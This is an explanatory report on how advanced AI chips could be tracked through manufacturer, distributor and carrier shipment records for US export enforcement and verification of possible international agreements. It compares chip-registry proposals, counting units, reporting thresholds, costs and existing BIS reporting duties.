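# Tracking advanced AI chips through manufacturer and distributor shipment records

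## How an AI chip travels from factory to data center

Tracking AI chips through shipment records means using the records of the companies that make and sell the chips to work out who holds how many, and where. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a data-center processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A shipment record shows what a company transferred, when, to whom and to which address. If every company that handles a chip keeps such records and they can be linked, they form a chain of custody, an unbroken account of who has held the chip since it was made. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a comparison of possible institutions for governing AI, treats the chain mainly as a way to assign responsibility. If someone diverts a chip to an unauthorized place, user or use, the last recorded holder is accountable.

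Governments took an interest in chips partly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to track. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone can copy, while chips are physical goods, and large-scale AI work often takes thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a handful of firms also dominate several key steps in making chips.

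### What governments want the records for

The immediate use of shipment tracking is export enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 BIS amended the EAR to control advanced computing chips, and it added to those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The aim, according to a more recent rule quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to keep certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology against US national security. China is the main concern.

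Until November 2026, the controls required a license to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also required one for shipments to any country if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in the most restricted group. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related companies. It also extended the requirement to data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from the restricted group.

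Chips that require an export license can sometimes be exported legally. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the US government in February 2026 licensed small shipments of the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, to specific customers in China. BIS therefore has to find out both whether licensed chips reached the customer on the license and whether other chips went somewhere they should not have. In both cases, the suspect is usually a buyer or a reseller.

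The second use, verifying an international agreement to limit AI development, is still hypothetical. Each state in such an agreement would want to know that the others were not hiding chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and allow large groups of chips only in monitored facilities. They concede that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists chain of custody among the possible tools. Firms would document each transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. However, a government that wanted to hide chips could pressure the companies that keep these records.

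### From design to circuit board

Nvidia designs its chips but pays foundries to make them. A foundry is a company that fabricates chips to other companies' designs, and Nvidia names TSMC, of Taiwan, and Samsung as foundries it uses. Nvidia first sends the foundry a design file and a purchase order. The foundry then prints many copies of the design, called dies, on each silicon wafer. Some dies on every wafer are defective. Foundries track wafers in numbered lots and usually bill by the wafer, so the first invoice in the chain does not give a number of chips.

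The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A memory shipment travels with ordinary trade documents: a commercial invoice, a packing list, and an air waybill, the carrier's document for air freight, which lists the contents and the parties. (For sea freight the equivalent is a bill of lading.)

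In CoWoS, the packaging process that Nvidia uses, machines mount the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a shared base. The result is a package, which is what most people mean by "a chip". Testing then separates the working packages from the failures. The test log matters for tracking because it is the first document that could show how many finished, working chips there are.

TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but a chip may go through several rounds of testing and be shipped more than once before it reaches a customer, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains. A tally of customs entries can therefore count the same chip two or three times before it has a buyer.

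Next, contract manufacturers mount the chip packages on circuit boards. Nvidia names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as companies that assemble, test and package its final products. Their production records can link each chip package to its board.

That makes seven named suppliers for foundry work, memory and final assembly, though the list is not exhaustive. It is short because a leading-edge fabrication plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. A government could count most of the Nvidia chips made last quarter by asking a dozen firms. It could not do the same for chips from Huawei, which Nvidia counts among its competitors and which answers to the Chinese government.

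### From server builder to data center

The number of firms involved grows quickly after the boards are made. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe Nvidia's sales channels. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which put the boards into complete computers. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors buy in bulk and almost always sell to resellers, which sell to the organizations that will run the machines. There are only a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but many smaller resellers around the world.

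The contrast with the factory end is largely due to the lower cost of becoming a reseller. A reseller needs customers, credit and somewhere to store the boxes. It may also do useful local work, such as arranging finance or installation, that a distributor doesn't want to do in every country. But when chips pass through resellers, nobody sees the whole route. The distributor has its invoice to the reseller, the reseller has its invoice to the next buyer, and Nvidia may have neither. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking every chip along its full route would not be feasible, given the number of intermediaries and jurisdictions.

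Each sale produces a series of documents. The buyer issues a purchase order and the seller a commercial invoice. A controlled export should also have a license, or a note of the exception that applies, and a statement from the buyer about the end user (the organization that will operate the chips) and the intended use. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically with the government and receives a transaction number. The carrier adds its waybill and tracking data. At the destination, a warehouse writes a receiving report that should match the quantities on the manifest.

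The US export filing misses many shipments because it covers only goods leaving the United States, and Nvidia's supply chain is mostly in Asia. A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Malaysia generates customs entries in those two places but no US filing, even though US export law still applies to the chips inside.

When servers arrive at a data center, staff log the delivery, bolt the servers into racks and enter them in an inventory, often with a map of where each machine sits. From then on, the organization that holds the chips has the best record of their location. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have the best record from the start for the AI chips they design for their own data centers, because a chip that a company designs and keeps for itself does not have to appear on a sales invoice.

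Repairs then gradually make the inventory out of date. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips per year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 annually. The study covers only one institution, and commercial operators may run their hardware harder or less carefully. But even a low rate matters to a database that lists individual chips, because each replacement has a new serial number and the old chip goes back to the manufacturer, to a repair shop or to scrap.

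Second-hand sales leave the fewest records. When one company sells used servers to another in the same country, there is no customs declaration, and the only record may be an invoice between the two firms. The original manufacturer has no particular reason to hear about the sale.

### What counts as one chip

Companies along this route use different units because they sell different things. The foundry counts wafers and dies, the packaging plant counts packages, the server builder counts servers, and the carrier counts boxes or pallets. The buyer of a very large system may order racks. The conversion between these units also changes with each generation of hardware, for example between Nvidia's H100 and its later GB200 system.

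| Unit | H100 system | GB200 system | Usual identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | One processor die per package | Two processor dies per package | Wafer lot and position, in factory records |
| Package | One processor with its memory | One processor with its memory | Identifier stored in the chip |
| Board | Typically one package per module, eight modules on a baseboard | Two packages and a general-purpose processor | Manufacturer's serial number, on a label and in software |
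| Server | Usually eight packages | Four packages per server tray | Server builder's serial number |
| Rack | Depends on the buyer's power and cooling | 72 packages | Rack serial number or owner's asset tag |

A single shipment can yield very different totals depending on what is counted. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes a batch of GB200 equipment that reached China through Indonesia as 32 racks holding 2,300 chips. At 72 packages a rack, the exact figure would be 2,304. The same goods could also be correctly counted as 576 server trays or 4,608 processor dies. Nvidia has not counted consistently either. In March 2025 it announced a future rack with 72 packages and named it NVL144, after the number of dies. An invoice for "32 units" therefore can't be used to count chips unless it also gives the exact model.

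Serial numbers have the same problem, since each one identifies an object at a single level. A server's serial number belongs to the chassis, so it stays the same when a technician replaces a board inside. Identifying the chips in a server therefore also requires a record of its board serial numbers, updated after every repair. Nvidia's management software can read both a board's serial number, which matches the one on its label, and a separate identifier for the processor, which isn't printed on any label.

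Labels are also easy to move. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler can strip an identifier from one chip and put it on another, or present a dummy with the right sticker. Advanced chips each hold a unique cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity to a remote computer, a process known as attestation. Attestation is much harder to fake than a sticker, but it only works when the chip has power and a connection, so a chip in a crate can be identified only by its label.

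### Measuring computing power instead

A count of chips treats a weak chip and a powerful one as the same thing. US export rules therefore use a measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list, which covers advanced chips, define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and most of an AI model's arithmetic consists of these operations. Each one counts as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest resulting TPP applies.

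Nvidia rates the most powerful version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Its brochures also give a figure twice as high, which relies on a shortcut for data full of zeros; the export rules ignore it.) Halving 989 gives 494.5 MacTOPS, so

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

With 8-bit numbers the chip works about twice as fast, but its score is almost the same. Speed is multiplied by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score much by quoting its speed at a different precision. Press coverage of the November 2026 rule offers a rough check on the score. The rule's threshold for data centers is 12 million TPP, which *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

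Under the copy of the EAR that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026, license applicants had to calculate the TPP of the item they wanted to export by adding up the TPP of every integrated circuit in it. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000.

Researchers more often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. Dividing a total TPP by 15,824, the TPP of one H100, converts it to this unit. A package in a GB200 rack has a TPP of about 40,000, or roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the 32 racks that went through Indonesia contain about 5,800. Scher and colleagues set their limit for unmonitored groups of chips at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the same unit for its estimates of smuggled chips. H100-equivalents can also be calculated from performance measures other than TPP, however,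 and two figures are comparable only if they are based on the same measure.

TPP also doesn't capture everything that makes a chip useful. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370, well under the main threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. By this measure, it counts as 15 percent of an H100. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits performance when a chip is running a finished model rather than training one. In April 2025, the US government began requiring licenses for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its bandwidth for connecting to other chips. In a tally of H100-equivalents, about seven H20s would still count as one H100.

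## What suppliers would record about past, current and planned shipments

Proposals for a chip registry, a central database of AI chips and their holders, go back to 2023. That March, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a directory linking every AI chip's unique ID to its final owner, so that inspectors could pick chips from it at random. In October, Fist and Grunewald recommended a registry of exported chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. Without such a record, an inspector would struggle to tell whether chips are missing.

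A year after Shavit's proposal, Harithas (2024) objected in *Chip Export Control* that the practical details of such a registry were still poorly defined. Many of these details can be worked out from documents that suppliers already produce.

### What each entry would contain

A workable entry needs about ten fields.

| Field | What the company enters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Serial number of each chip or board, and of the server around it | Matching the entry to a physical object |
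| Model | Exact product name | Converting the entry to TPP or H100-equivalents |
| Quantity | Number of chip packages | Catching missing serial numbers, and "units" that are really servers or racks |
| Seller | Legal name, address and company number | Tracing the chip backwards |
| Buyer | The company on the invoice | Tracing the chip forwards |
| Ultimate owner | The parent at the top of the buyer's corporate group, and the country of its headquarters | Deciding whether the sale needs a license |
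| End user | The organization that will operate the chips, or "not yet known" | Checking the stated use |
| Delivery address | The building that receives the goods | Sending an inspector |
| Date | Day of dispatch and day of receipt | Spotting goods that never arrive |
| Authorization | License number, license exception, or the reason that neither applies | Checking the sale against the rules |

Four of these fields describe who has the chips and where, because the buyer, the ultimate owner and the firm at the delivery address are often different. A cloud company may buy servers through a leasing subsidiary, put them in a building that another firm runs, and rent them to a third. The subsidiary is the buyer, the cloud company's parent is the ultimate owner, and the delivery address is the other firm's building. According to CNAS's paper, some owners may be unable to physically reach their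 chips and would have to go through the firm that can. An entry should therefore also name a contact at the delivery address.

The ultimate owner is probably the hardest field for a seller to fill in correctly. The US license rules also depend on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, so the seller has to find out who owns the company named on the purchase order. The seller can check a company register, but in many countries the register lists only the immediate shareholders.

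Sastry and colleagues suggest identifying each chip by a physical mark added during production, but they leave open how to do that cheaply without damaging the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny, random manufacturing differences into a fingerprint for the individual chip. Until such a method is ready, a registry could use the serial numbers on the boards, although someone could swap the labels.

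### The events that create an entry

Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin with the fabrication of processors and memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. But companies could start listing individual chips only at the test that follows packaging. When a server builder installs the chips in a server, the builder's entry should link the server's serial number to the chips' serial numbers. Otherwise the same chips could enter the registry twice, once as chips and once as a server.

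The seller should report each transfer when the goods leave, and the buyer should report it when they arrive. If the buyer's report is missing after a few weeks, someone should follow up by phone. Installation needs its own report because a buyer can leave a server in a warehouse for months or resell it from there. The operator reports installation once the server is in its rack, taking the serial numbers from the management software rather than the packing list.

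Returns, losses and destruction take chips out of service, and each gives a dishonest holder an excuse for a missing chip. CNAS's proposal would require owners to report chips they resell, lose or destroy. A registry could ask for a police report or insurance claim with each loss, because a company that had secretly sold its chips might report them as lost. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would count broken and surplus chips as working until officials had overseen their destruction and issued a certificate, and it would ban salvaging parts without permission. This strict rule makes sense because a repair shop can sometimes revive a failed board.

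A registry that relied on sales would miss two further events. A company may move servers from one of its data centers to another, perhaps in a different country, without selling anything. Or a new parent company may buy the operator, which changes the ultimate owner but doesn't move the chips. The registry would need a report in both cases.

### A server that passes through four companies

Suppose a server builder in Taiwan assembles a server with eight H100s and sells it to a distributor in the Netherlands. The distributor sells it to a reseller in Poland, which sells it to a Polish AI company with no foreign parent. In September one of the chips fails.

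| Date | Event | Who reports | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Manufacture of the server | Server builder | One server serial number, linked to eight chip serial numbers |
| March 20 | Transfer | Builder and distributor | Delivery to a warehouse in Rotterdam; end user not yet known; no license required |
| April 14 | Transfer | Distributor and reseller | Delivery to a data center in Warsaw; end user is the AI company |
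| April 15 | Transfer | Reseller and AI company | Same address and end user; the AI company is now the owner |
| April 21 | Installation | AI company | Server and eight chips confirmed, with rack position |
| September 9 | Return | AI company and builder | One failed chip goes back; one replacement arrives |

The reseller sends an invoice but never handles the server, which a truck takes straight from Rotterdam to Warsaw. This arrangement is common in the trade. A record that gave only the buyer's address would place the eight chips in the reseller's office. No customs entry would show that the server is in Poland, because the truck crosses from one EU country to another without a customs declaration.

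Suppose the reseller doesn't report its sale. The distributor's entry names the reseller as the buyer, and the AI company's installation report names it as the supplier, so the gap is easy to find. But if the AI company also doesn't report the installation, the records will continue to show the server as the reseller's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making the last recorded holder accountable for a missing chip. This would give the reseller a reason to report the sale promptly, because it would be accountable for the server until it did.

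By the end of September the registry should contain nine chips from this story, eight in Warsaw and a broken one with the builder.

### Past sales

A registry that started today with newly made chips would miss the chips companies have already sold. CNAS's paper estimated the stock of exported controlled chips at about one million in late 2023, and production has grown greatly since.

Scher and colleagues would look for older chips in manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. Their list of suppliers includes chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq, and the big server builders. An investigator would start with a chip designer's sales by model and customer. If a customer was a server builder or distributor, the investigator would ask for that company's sales too, and continue until they reached an organization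 that runs the machines. That organization would confirm the serial numbers it holds.

Suppliers already keep some of these records. According to EMSNow's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*, an industry account that covers chips of all kinds, members of the Semiconductor Industry Association regularly audit their distributors' sales data. They also collect end-use certificates from customers and ask for more where the risk is higher. Warranty registrations and repair tickets also help, because they usually contain a serial number and an address.

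Chips become harder to trace with each sale. If investigators could recover 90 percent of the records at each of three successive sales, they could follow about 73 percent of the chips through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Small resellers go out of business, and old invoices often give a model and quantity but no serial numbers. US export rules require companies to keep their export records for five years. Nvidia began shipping the A100, the H100's predecessor, in 2020, so some companies may have lawfully discarded records of the earliest sales.

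Sales records also show who bought a chip rather than where it is now, and Scher and colleagues mainly want them as a check on what owners declare. Their draft agreement would require each state, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, to submit a register of every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type, quantity, connections between chips and, where available, serial numbers. A state would presumably compile its register by making owners report to it, then compare the result with the suppliers' sales records. If Dell's records showed 4,000 chips going to a company that declared 3,000, officials would know to inspect that company.

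### Current transfers

For new sales, the main choice is whether suppliers report each transfer immediately or file monthly or quarterly reports. Immediate reporting makes it possible to catch a shipment in transit, but the reports contain more mistakes because warehouses sometimes ship the wrong pallet and customers sometimes reject deliveries. Periodic reporting gives the accounts department time to correct the figures, but it also gives smugglers time to move chips before the transfer is reported.

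Harithas proposes that carriers send BIS monthly reports of consignments that have not arrived within a set period of two to four weeks. If the period is four weeks and a consignment becomes overdue just after a report has gone in, BIS will hear about it roughly two months after dispatch, which is enough time for a server to reach almost any country. An automatic alert on the day a delivery became overdue would be considerably better, and it should not be hard to set up for a carrier that already tracks its parcels.

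In a periodic report, a company could list either the chips it holds on the last day of the quarter or everything it bought and sold during the quarter. If a reseller received 200 chips in January and sold them in February, it would report none of them in a list of its holdings at the end of March. A list of transactions would show both the purchase and the sale.

The register in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is a list of the first kind, which each state must update at least every 90 days. That is less of a weakness than it would be for a reseller, because states must also announce transfers separately and large groups of chips rarely move. The 90-day limit applies to states, so chip owners would have to report earlier to give their state time to check the information and pass it on.

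Suppliers could sensibly combine the two methods. The seller and the buyer would each report a transfer within a few working days, and every holder above a certain size would confirm its full stock once a quarter. If the holder filled in the quarterly list honestly, it would reveal transfers that neither party had reported.

### Planned shipments

Suppliers also know a good deal about future shipments. Chip designers book foundry capacity and buy memory many months before they have finished chips to sell, and those commitments show roughly how many chips will be made. Orders placed with designers, server builders and distributors show who hopes to get them. A government could use this information to decide how many license officers or inspectors it will need, and in which countries.

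Orders are a poor guide to where chips will go. When chips are scarce, customers place the same order with several sellers and cancel the others once one seller delivers. If a company wants 1,000 eight-chip servers and orders the full amount from each of three resellers, the order books will show 24,000 chips, but the company will end up with 8,000. If a data center falls behind schedule, its owner may ask the supplier to deliver somewhere else, or may sell its place in the queue to another firm.

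For this reason, planned shipments need their own kind of entry, kept out of the count of existing chips. Each entry would contain an order number, which the seller would quote when the goods left. Until then, the seller would mark the order as open, changed or cancelled. The changes may be the most useful part. If a customer replaces the end user or the delivery address a week before dispatch, an export officer would want to know before the goods leave. Harithas's scheme includes a simple version of this, in which the buyer would have to name an approved carrier at the point of sale and the seller would have to cancel the sale if the buyer didn't.

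Advance notice of a transfer is more definite than an order because it concerns particular chips that exist and are about to move. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues again gives this duty to states. A government would have to notify the coalition's technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer, domestic or international. The body would have to approve the transfer, and its inspectors could watch it. For international transfers, the sending and receiving governments would also agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a transfer could go ahead with notice given as soon as practicable.

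To meet a 14-day deadline, a government would need notice from the supplier perhaps three or four weeks before dispatch. This would burden companies that ship servers within days of an order. The delay matters much less for a large data center, whose owner plans the delivery months ahead.

### Who would report to whom

The proposals differ mostly in who would do the reporting and whether they track individual chips.

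| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-owner directory (March 2023) | Companies along the supply chain, then data-center operators | A directory that all participating states trust | Each chip's ID and its owner |
| Registry of exported chips (October 2023) | Exporters, then chip owners | BIS | Each chip's ID and owner; possibly no purchases of eight chips or fewer |
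| International registry (February 2024) | Producers, sellers and resellers | A ledger open to audit | Each transfer; possibly only certain models or volumes |
| Certified sellers and digital waybills (April 2024) | Sellers and carriers | BIS and customs | Each consignment |
| Draft US–China-led agreement (2025) | Suppliers provide sales records; states provide the register | National authorities; the coalition's technical body | Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available |

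Shavit's directory has the widest reach and would be the hardest to set up. Shavit observes that no single verifier can monitor an international supply chain, so states that distrust one another would have to trust the same list. Shavit is more optimistic about the companies that buy the chips. AI chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so most buyers are data-center operators, which can easily keep track of their equipment and report when they pass it on. That is still a reasonable description of the big operators, but it fits a small reseller with a rented storeroom much less well.

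CNAS's registry would need only one government. BIS would review export license applications with a presumption of approval, meaning it would normally grant them, and would make reporting a condition of the license. BIS already attaches similar reporting conditions to some exports of high-performance computers. For large exports, the same paper also recommends requiring a contract in which the end user promises to get a BIS license before reselling the chips. Such contracts let the seller bind companies that BIS can't easily reach. But a registry based on US export licenses would contain no Chinese-made chips and few that stayed in the United States.

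BIS could also collect this information in the license application. The seller would identify the chips, the recipient and any transfers it already expected. Companies with a good record of compliance could then skip the license if they reported every resale and relocation. These reports would cover relocations that a sales-based registry misses.

Sastry and colleagues would require everyone who makes or sells the chips, including resellers, to record their shipments in a ledger. Auditors could then use the ledger to identify the company where a chip went missing. Sastry and colleagues do not settle who would run the ledger. This is a large omission because a company in Malaysia might answer a request from its own government but ignore one from the US government.

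### The CSIS scheme

Harithas, a former trade negotiator for Singapore, makes a deliberately more modest proposal in a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. It would track consignments rather than individual chips.

Distributors, resellers and carriers would first attend a workshop run by BIS and local customs officials. It would cover export rules, smuggling tactics and know-your-customer checks, in which a seller looks into who a customer is and what it will do with the goods. They would take a test at the end and a refresher at least once a year. Only companies that passed could join the approved list, and BIS could remove any that were careless with their checks.

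Each sale would then get a digital waybill with a QR code or similar tag. The waybill would state the goods, their quantity and value, their origin and destination, and the carrier. Customs officers would sign it electronically at every inspection. The carrier would need approval, based on its five-year record of violations, its finances, background checks on its staff and the directness of its routes. The carrier would also send BIS the monthly reports of overdue consignments.

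The scheme also offers the companies incentives, which the other proposals mostly neglect. According to the summary in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* (2024), distributors and resellers would receive a share of the fee on each waybill, and carriers that submitted to audits would be processed faster at ports after the first year. Insurers might also charge less for shipments that are easier to trace.

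The waybill would work best against forged customs papers and theft or diversion in transit. It would do much less to stop a front company, which buys chips for a hidden customer. Such a company can order a server, receive it at the stated address and sign for it on time, so the carrier has nothing to report. The scheme would miss any later sale, because the front company would not issue a new waybill. Harithas accepts that some shell companies will get through, and argues that enforcement should aim for an acceptable level of failure. But a government that wants to count chips by country would need a record that continues after delivery.

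### Drug tracing as a precedent

The United States already has a tracing system of roughly this kind for prescription drugs. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, manufacturers label each package with a barcode containing its product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. Sellers give buyers a record of each transaction. Companies may trade only with properly licensed or registered partners, and they must keep their records for six years.

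Congress allowed ten years for this, but it took longer. Companies began exchanging records for each lot of drugs in 2015. Manufacturers were supposed to add serial numbers to packages by November 2017, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement by a year. The last stage, electronic tracing of each package, was due in November 2023. The FDA first gave everyone another year, then granted exemptions that ended in May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers and November 2025 for larger pharmacies. It gave small pharmacies until November 2026, 13 years after the law passed.

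The long delays came when thousands of companies had to exchange data in a common format and resolve mismatches between the boxes and the file. Printing the serial numbers was easier. Chip suppliers would have a head start because their boards already have serial numbers and far fewer units pass through the chain. They should still expect trouble with the data exchange, and the small firms at the end of the chain would probably need the most time.

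Two features of the drug system would not suit chips. First, the FDA has no central database of every package. Each company keeps its own records, and when the agency investigates a suspicious drug, it asks the companies one after another. This protects business information and works well for tracing a particular package, but it would be a slow way to count the H100s in Poland. Second, drug tracking can stop at the pharmacy because patients use up the medicine, whereas a chip may work for many years after its first sale and change owners several times.

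Old stock was also an easier problem for drugs than it would be for chips. The FDA exempted packages without serial numbers that were already in the supply chain, knowing they would expire within a few years. A chip registry that exempted old stock would leave out a large amount of useful computing power for much longer.

### Trade secrets

Chip suppliers have good commercial reasons to dislike these proposals. Their customer lists and delivery volumes are valuable to competitors, and disclosing their order books can move their share prices. Resellers also worry that a distributor who learns their customers' names could offer to sell to those customers directly.

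Governments would have to protect the data from spies as well as competitors. Sastry and colleagues discuss this danger for a different proposal, in which cloud companies and AI developers would report large training runs to a regulator. The regulator would attract commercial and state spies, and an employee who left it for one of the reporting companies could take valuable knowledge along. A chip registry would contain less about how companies build their models, but it would give the location of every large group of chips, which might interest a foreign military more.

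One answer is to collect less. A registry doesn't need prices, although the CSIS waybill includes the value of the goods. Companies can also report directly to the government, so a reseller's customer list never reaches the distributor. Officials can also restrict who sees which records. Scher and colleagues would give national authorities the complete sales records and let international inspectors check only limited samples. Planned orders need the tightest protection, and a government that couldn't provide it would do better not to collect them in detail. These measures would not remove the risk of a break-in at the agency that holds the database.

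### Privacy and thresholds

In 1999 Intel put a unique serial number into each Pentium III, a processor for personal computers. Harithas recalls that the public reaction was so hostile Intel quickly released a tool to switch the number off and left it out of later models. This is partly why Harithas prefers waybills to a chip registry.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because ordinary people rarely buy data-center chips, which cost around $40,000 each, so most of the names in the registry would belong to companies. Still, Sastry and colleagues want governments to work out beforehand how a corrupt or oppressive official could misuse the data, and whether to exempt small customers. They note that governments already track many economic transactions. For example, US businesses have to report cash payments of more than $10,000 to the tax authorities.

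Most of the proposals include or consider a threshold. CNAS's paper suggests that BIS could exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspections, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. An eight-chip H100 server is worth about $320,000, at about $40,000 per chip. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents and ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales below it.

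A buyer can get under any threshold by splitting an order. A smuggler with 100 front companies could buy one eight-chip server through each and end up with 800 chips that no exempt seller had reported. The cash rule addresses this by also covering two or more related payments that together exceed $10,000. A chip rule could likewise add up a corporate group's purchases over a year, but the seller would have to know which buyers were related, and front companies are set up to hide that. It would be safer to exempt small buyers from inspections and quarterly returns but still have the seller record each sale.

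### The cost of reporting

The cost to the government looks small. CNAS's paper estimated in 2023 that BIS could set up a registry and run a pilot inspection program for less than $1 million. A full program would cost about $11 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 staff, mainly to inspect chips at offices around the world. CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, a later essay by Harithas, puts Nvidia's 2023 shipments at over a million leading-edge chips worth about $40,000 each, or more than $40 billion in total. The full program would have cost about 0.03 percent of that year's sales.

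These estimates leave out what companies would spend, and they may also be too low for BIS. Export Compliance Daily reported that in March 2024 the head of BIS was asking Congress for money to replace computer systems from the mid-2000s that ran on 1990s technology. Adding a new registry to those systems would be risky.

Large suppliers could probably draw most of the fields from their existing sales software. Small resellers would find this harder because many have no compliance staff, and Harithas found that they often could not afford the better tools for checking customers. The workshops and the share of waybill fees are meant to help, although the fee would presumably make the chips slightly more expensive for honest buyers. Exempting small resellers would be cheaper, but it would remove reports from the companies whose sales are hardest to trace by other means.

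## Reporting duties that already exist in law

Companies already send the US government some of the information a chip registry would hold. It arrives in separate files because Congress and the agencies created each reporting duty for a different purpose. Few of these duties continue after the chips reach their first buyer.

US law distinguishes exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another (such as a server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia), and in-country transfers, which change the end user or end use within one foreign country. BIS's license rules for AI chips apply to all three, because BIS claims authority over chips that foreign foundries make with US technology. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip remains under those rules after a foreign company builds it into a server. But the routine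 reports mostly cover exports from the United States.

### Export filings

Companies exporting goods from the US must file Electronic Export Information with US customs and the Census Bureau. They may skip the filing for goods worth $2,500 or less, unless the goods need a license. An H100 costs about 16 times that, so the exemption hardly matters for AI chips. The filing is due two hours before takeoff for air freight and 24 hours before loading for sea freight. Officials can still stop the goods after the filing, but two hours is too short to investigate an unfamiliar buyer.

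An export filing lists the exporter, the foreign recipient, the country of destination, a trade code, the quantity, the value, the carrier, and the license or exception that applies. For AI chips, it also lists their classification number on the US control list. The classification number helps because the trade codes for computers don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. But the filing has no field for the serial numbers of chips or servers.

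Filers must also classify the recipient, and one option is "reseller". An analyst could therefore list the AI chips that US exporters sent to foreign resellers. No later filing would show where the resellers sent the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, the chapter of the EAR on special reports, also requires semiannual reports on exports of certain goods that the United States controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on arms and dual-use goods. These reports contribute little to tracking AI chips because they leave out reexports and because the main AI chip entries on the US control list are American additions that the other countries never agreed to.

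An older duty in the same chapter is closer to what a registry would need, because it already requires serial numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 743* calls it post-shipment verification reporting for high-performance computers. Exporters who send computers above a certain speed to China and some other countries must report the end user, model numbers, quantities and serial numbers.

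### License applications

License applications are the best official source on planned shipments. The application names the purchaser, any intermediaries, the end user, the goods, the quantity and the intended use. Under *Part 748* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, which covers applications, the applicant's and the recipient's certifications become part of the license's terms.

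An export license sets only the maximum number of chips a company may ship. It normally lasts four years, and a company with permission to ship 10,000 chips may end up shipping 2,000. When goods leave the United States, officials can work out how many were shipped under a license because every export filing gives the license number. A server that goes straight from Taiwan to its buyer has no US export filing, so BIS knows how many chips it authorized but not how many were shipped, unless it made reporting a condition of the license.

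BIS can attach conditions to export licenses case by case, such as confirmation of delivery, a ban on resale or a right to inspect. Outsiders can't tell how often it does so for AI chips, because US law keeps most licensing information confidential.

### How long companies must keep their records

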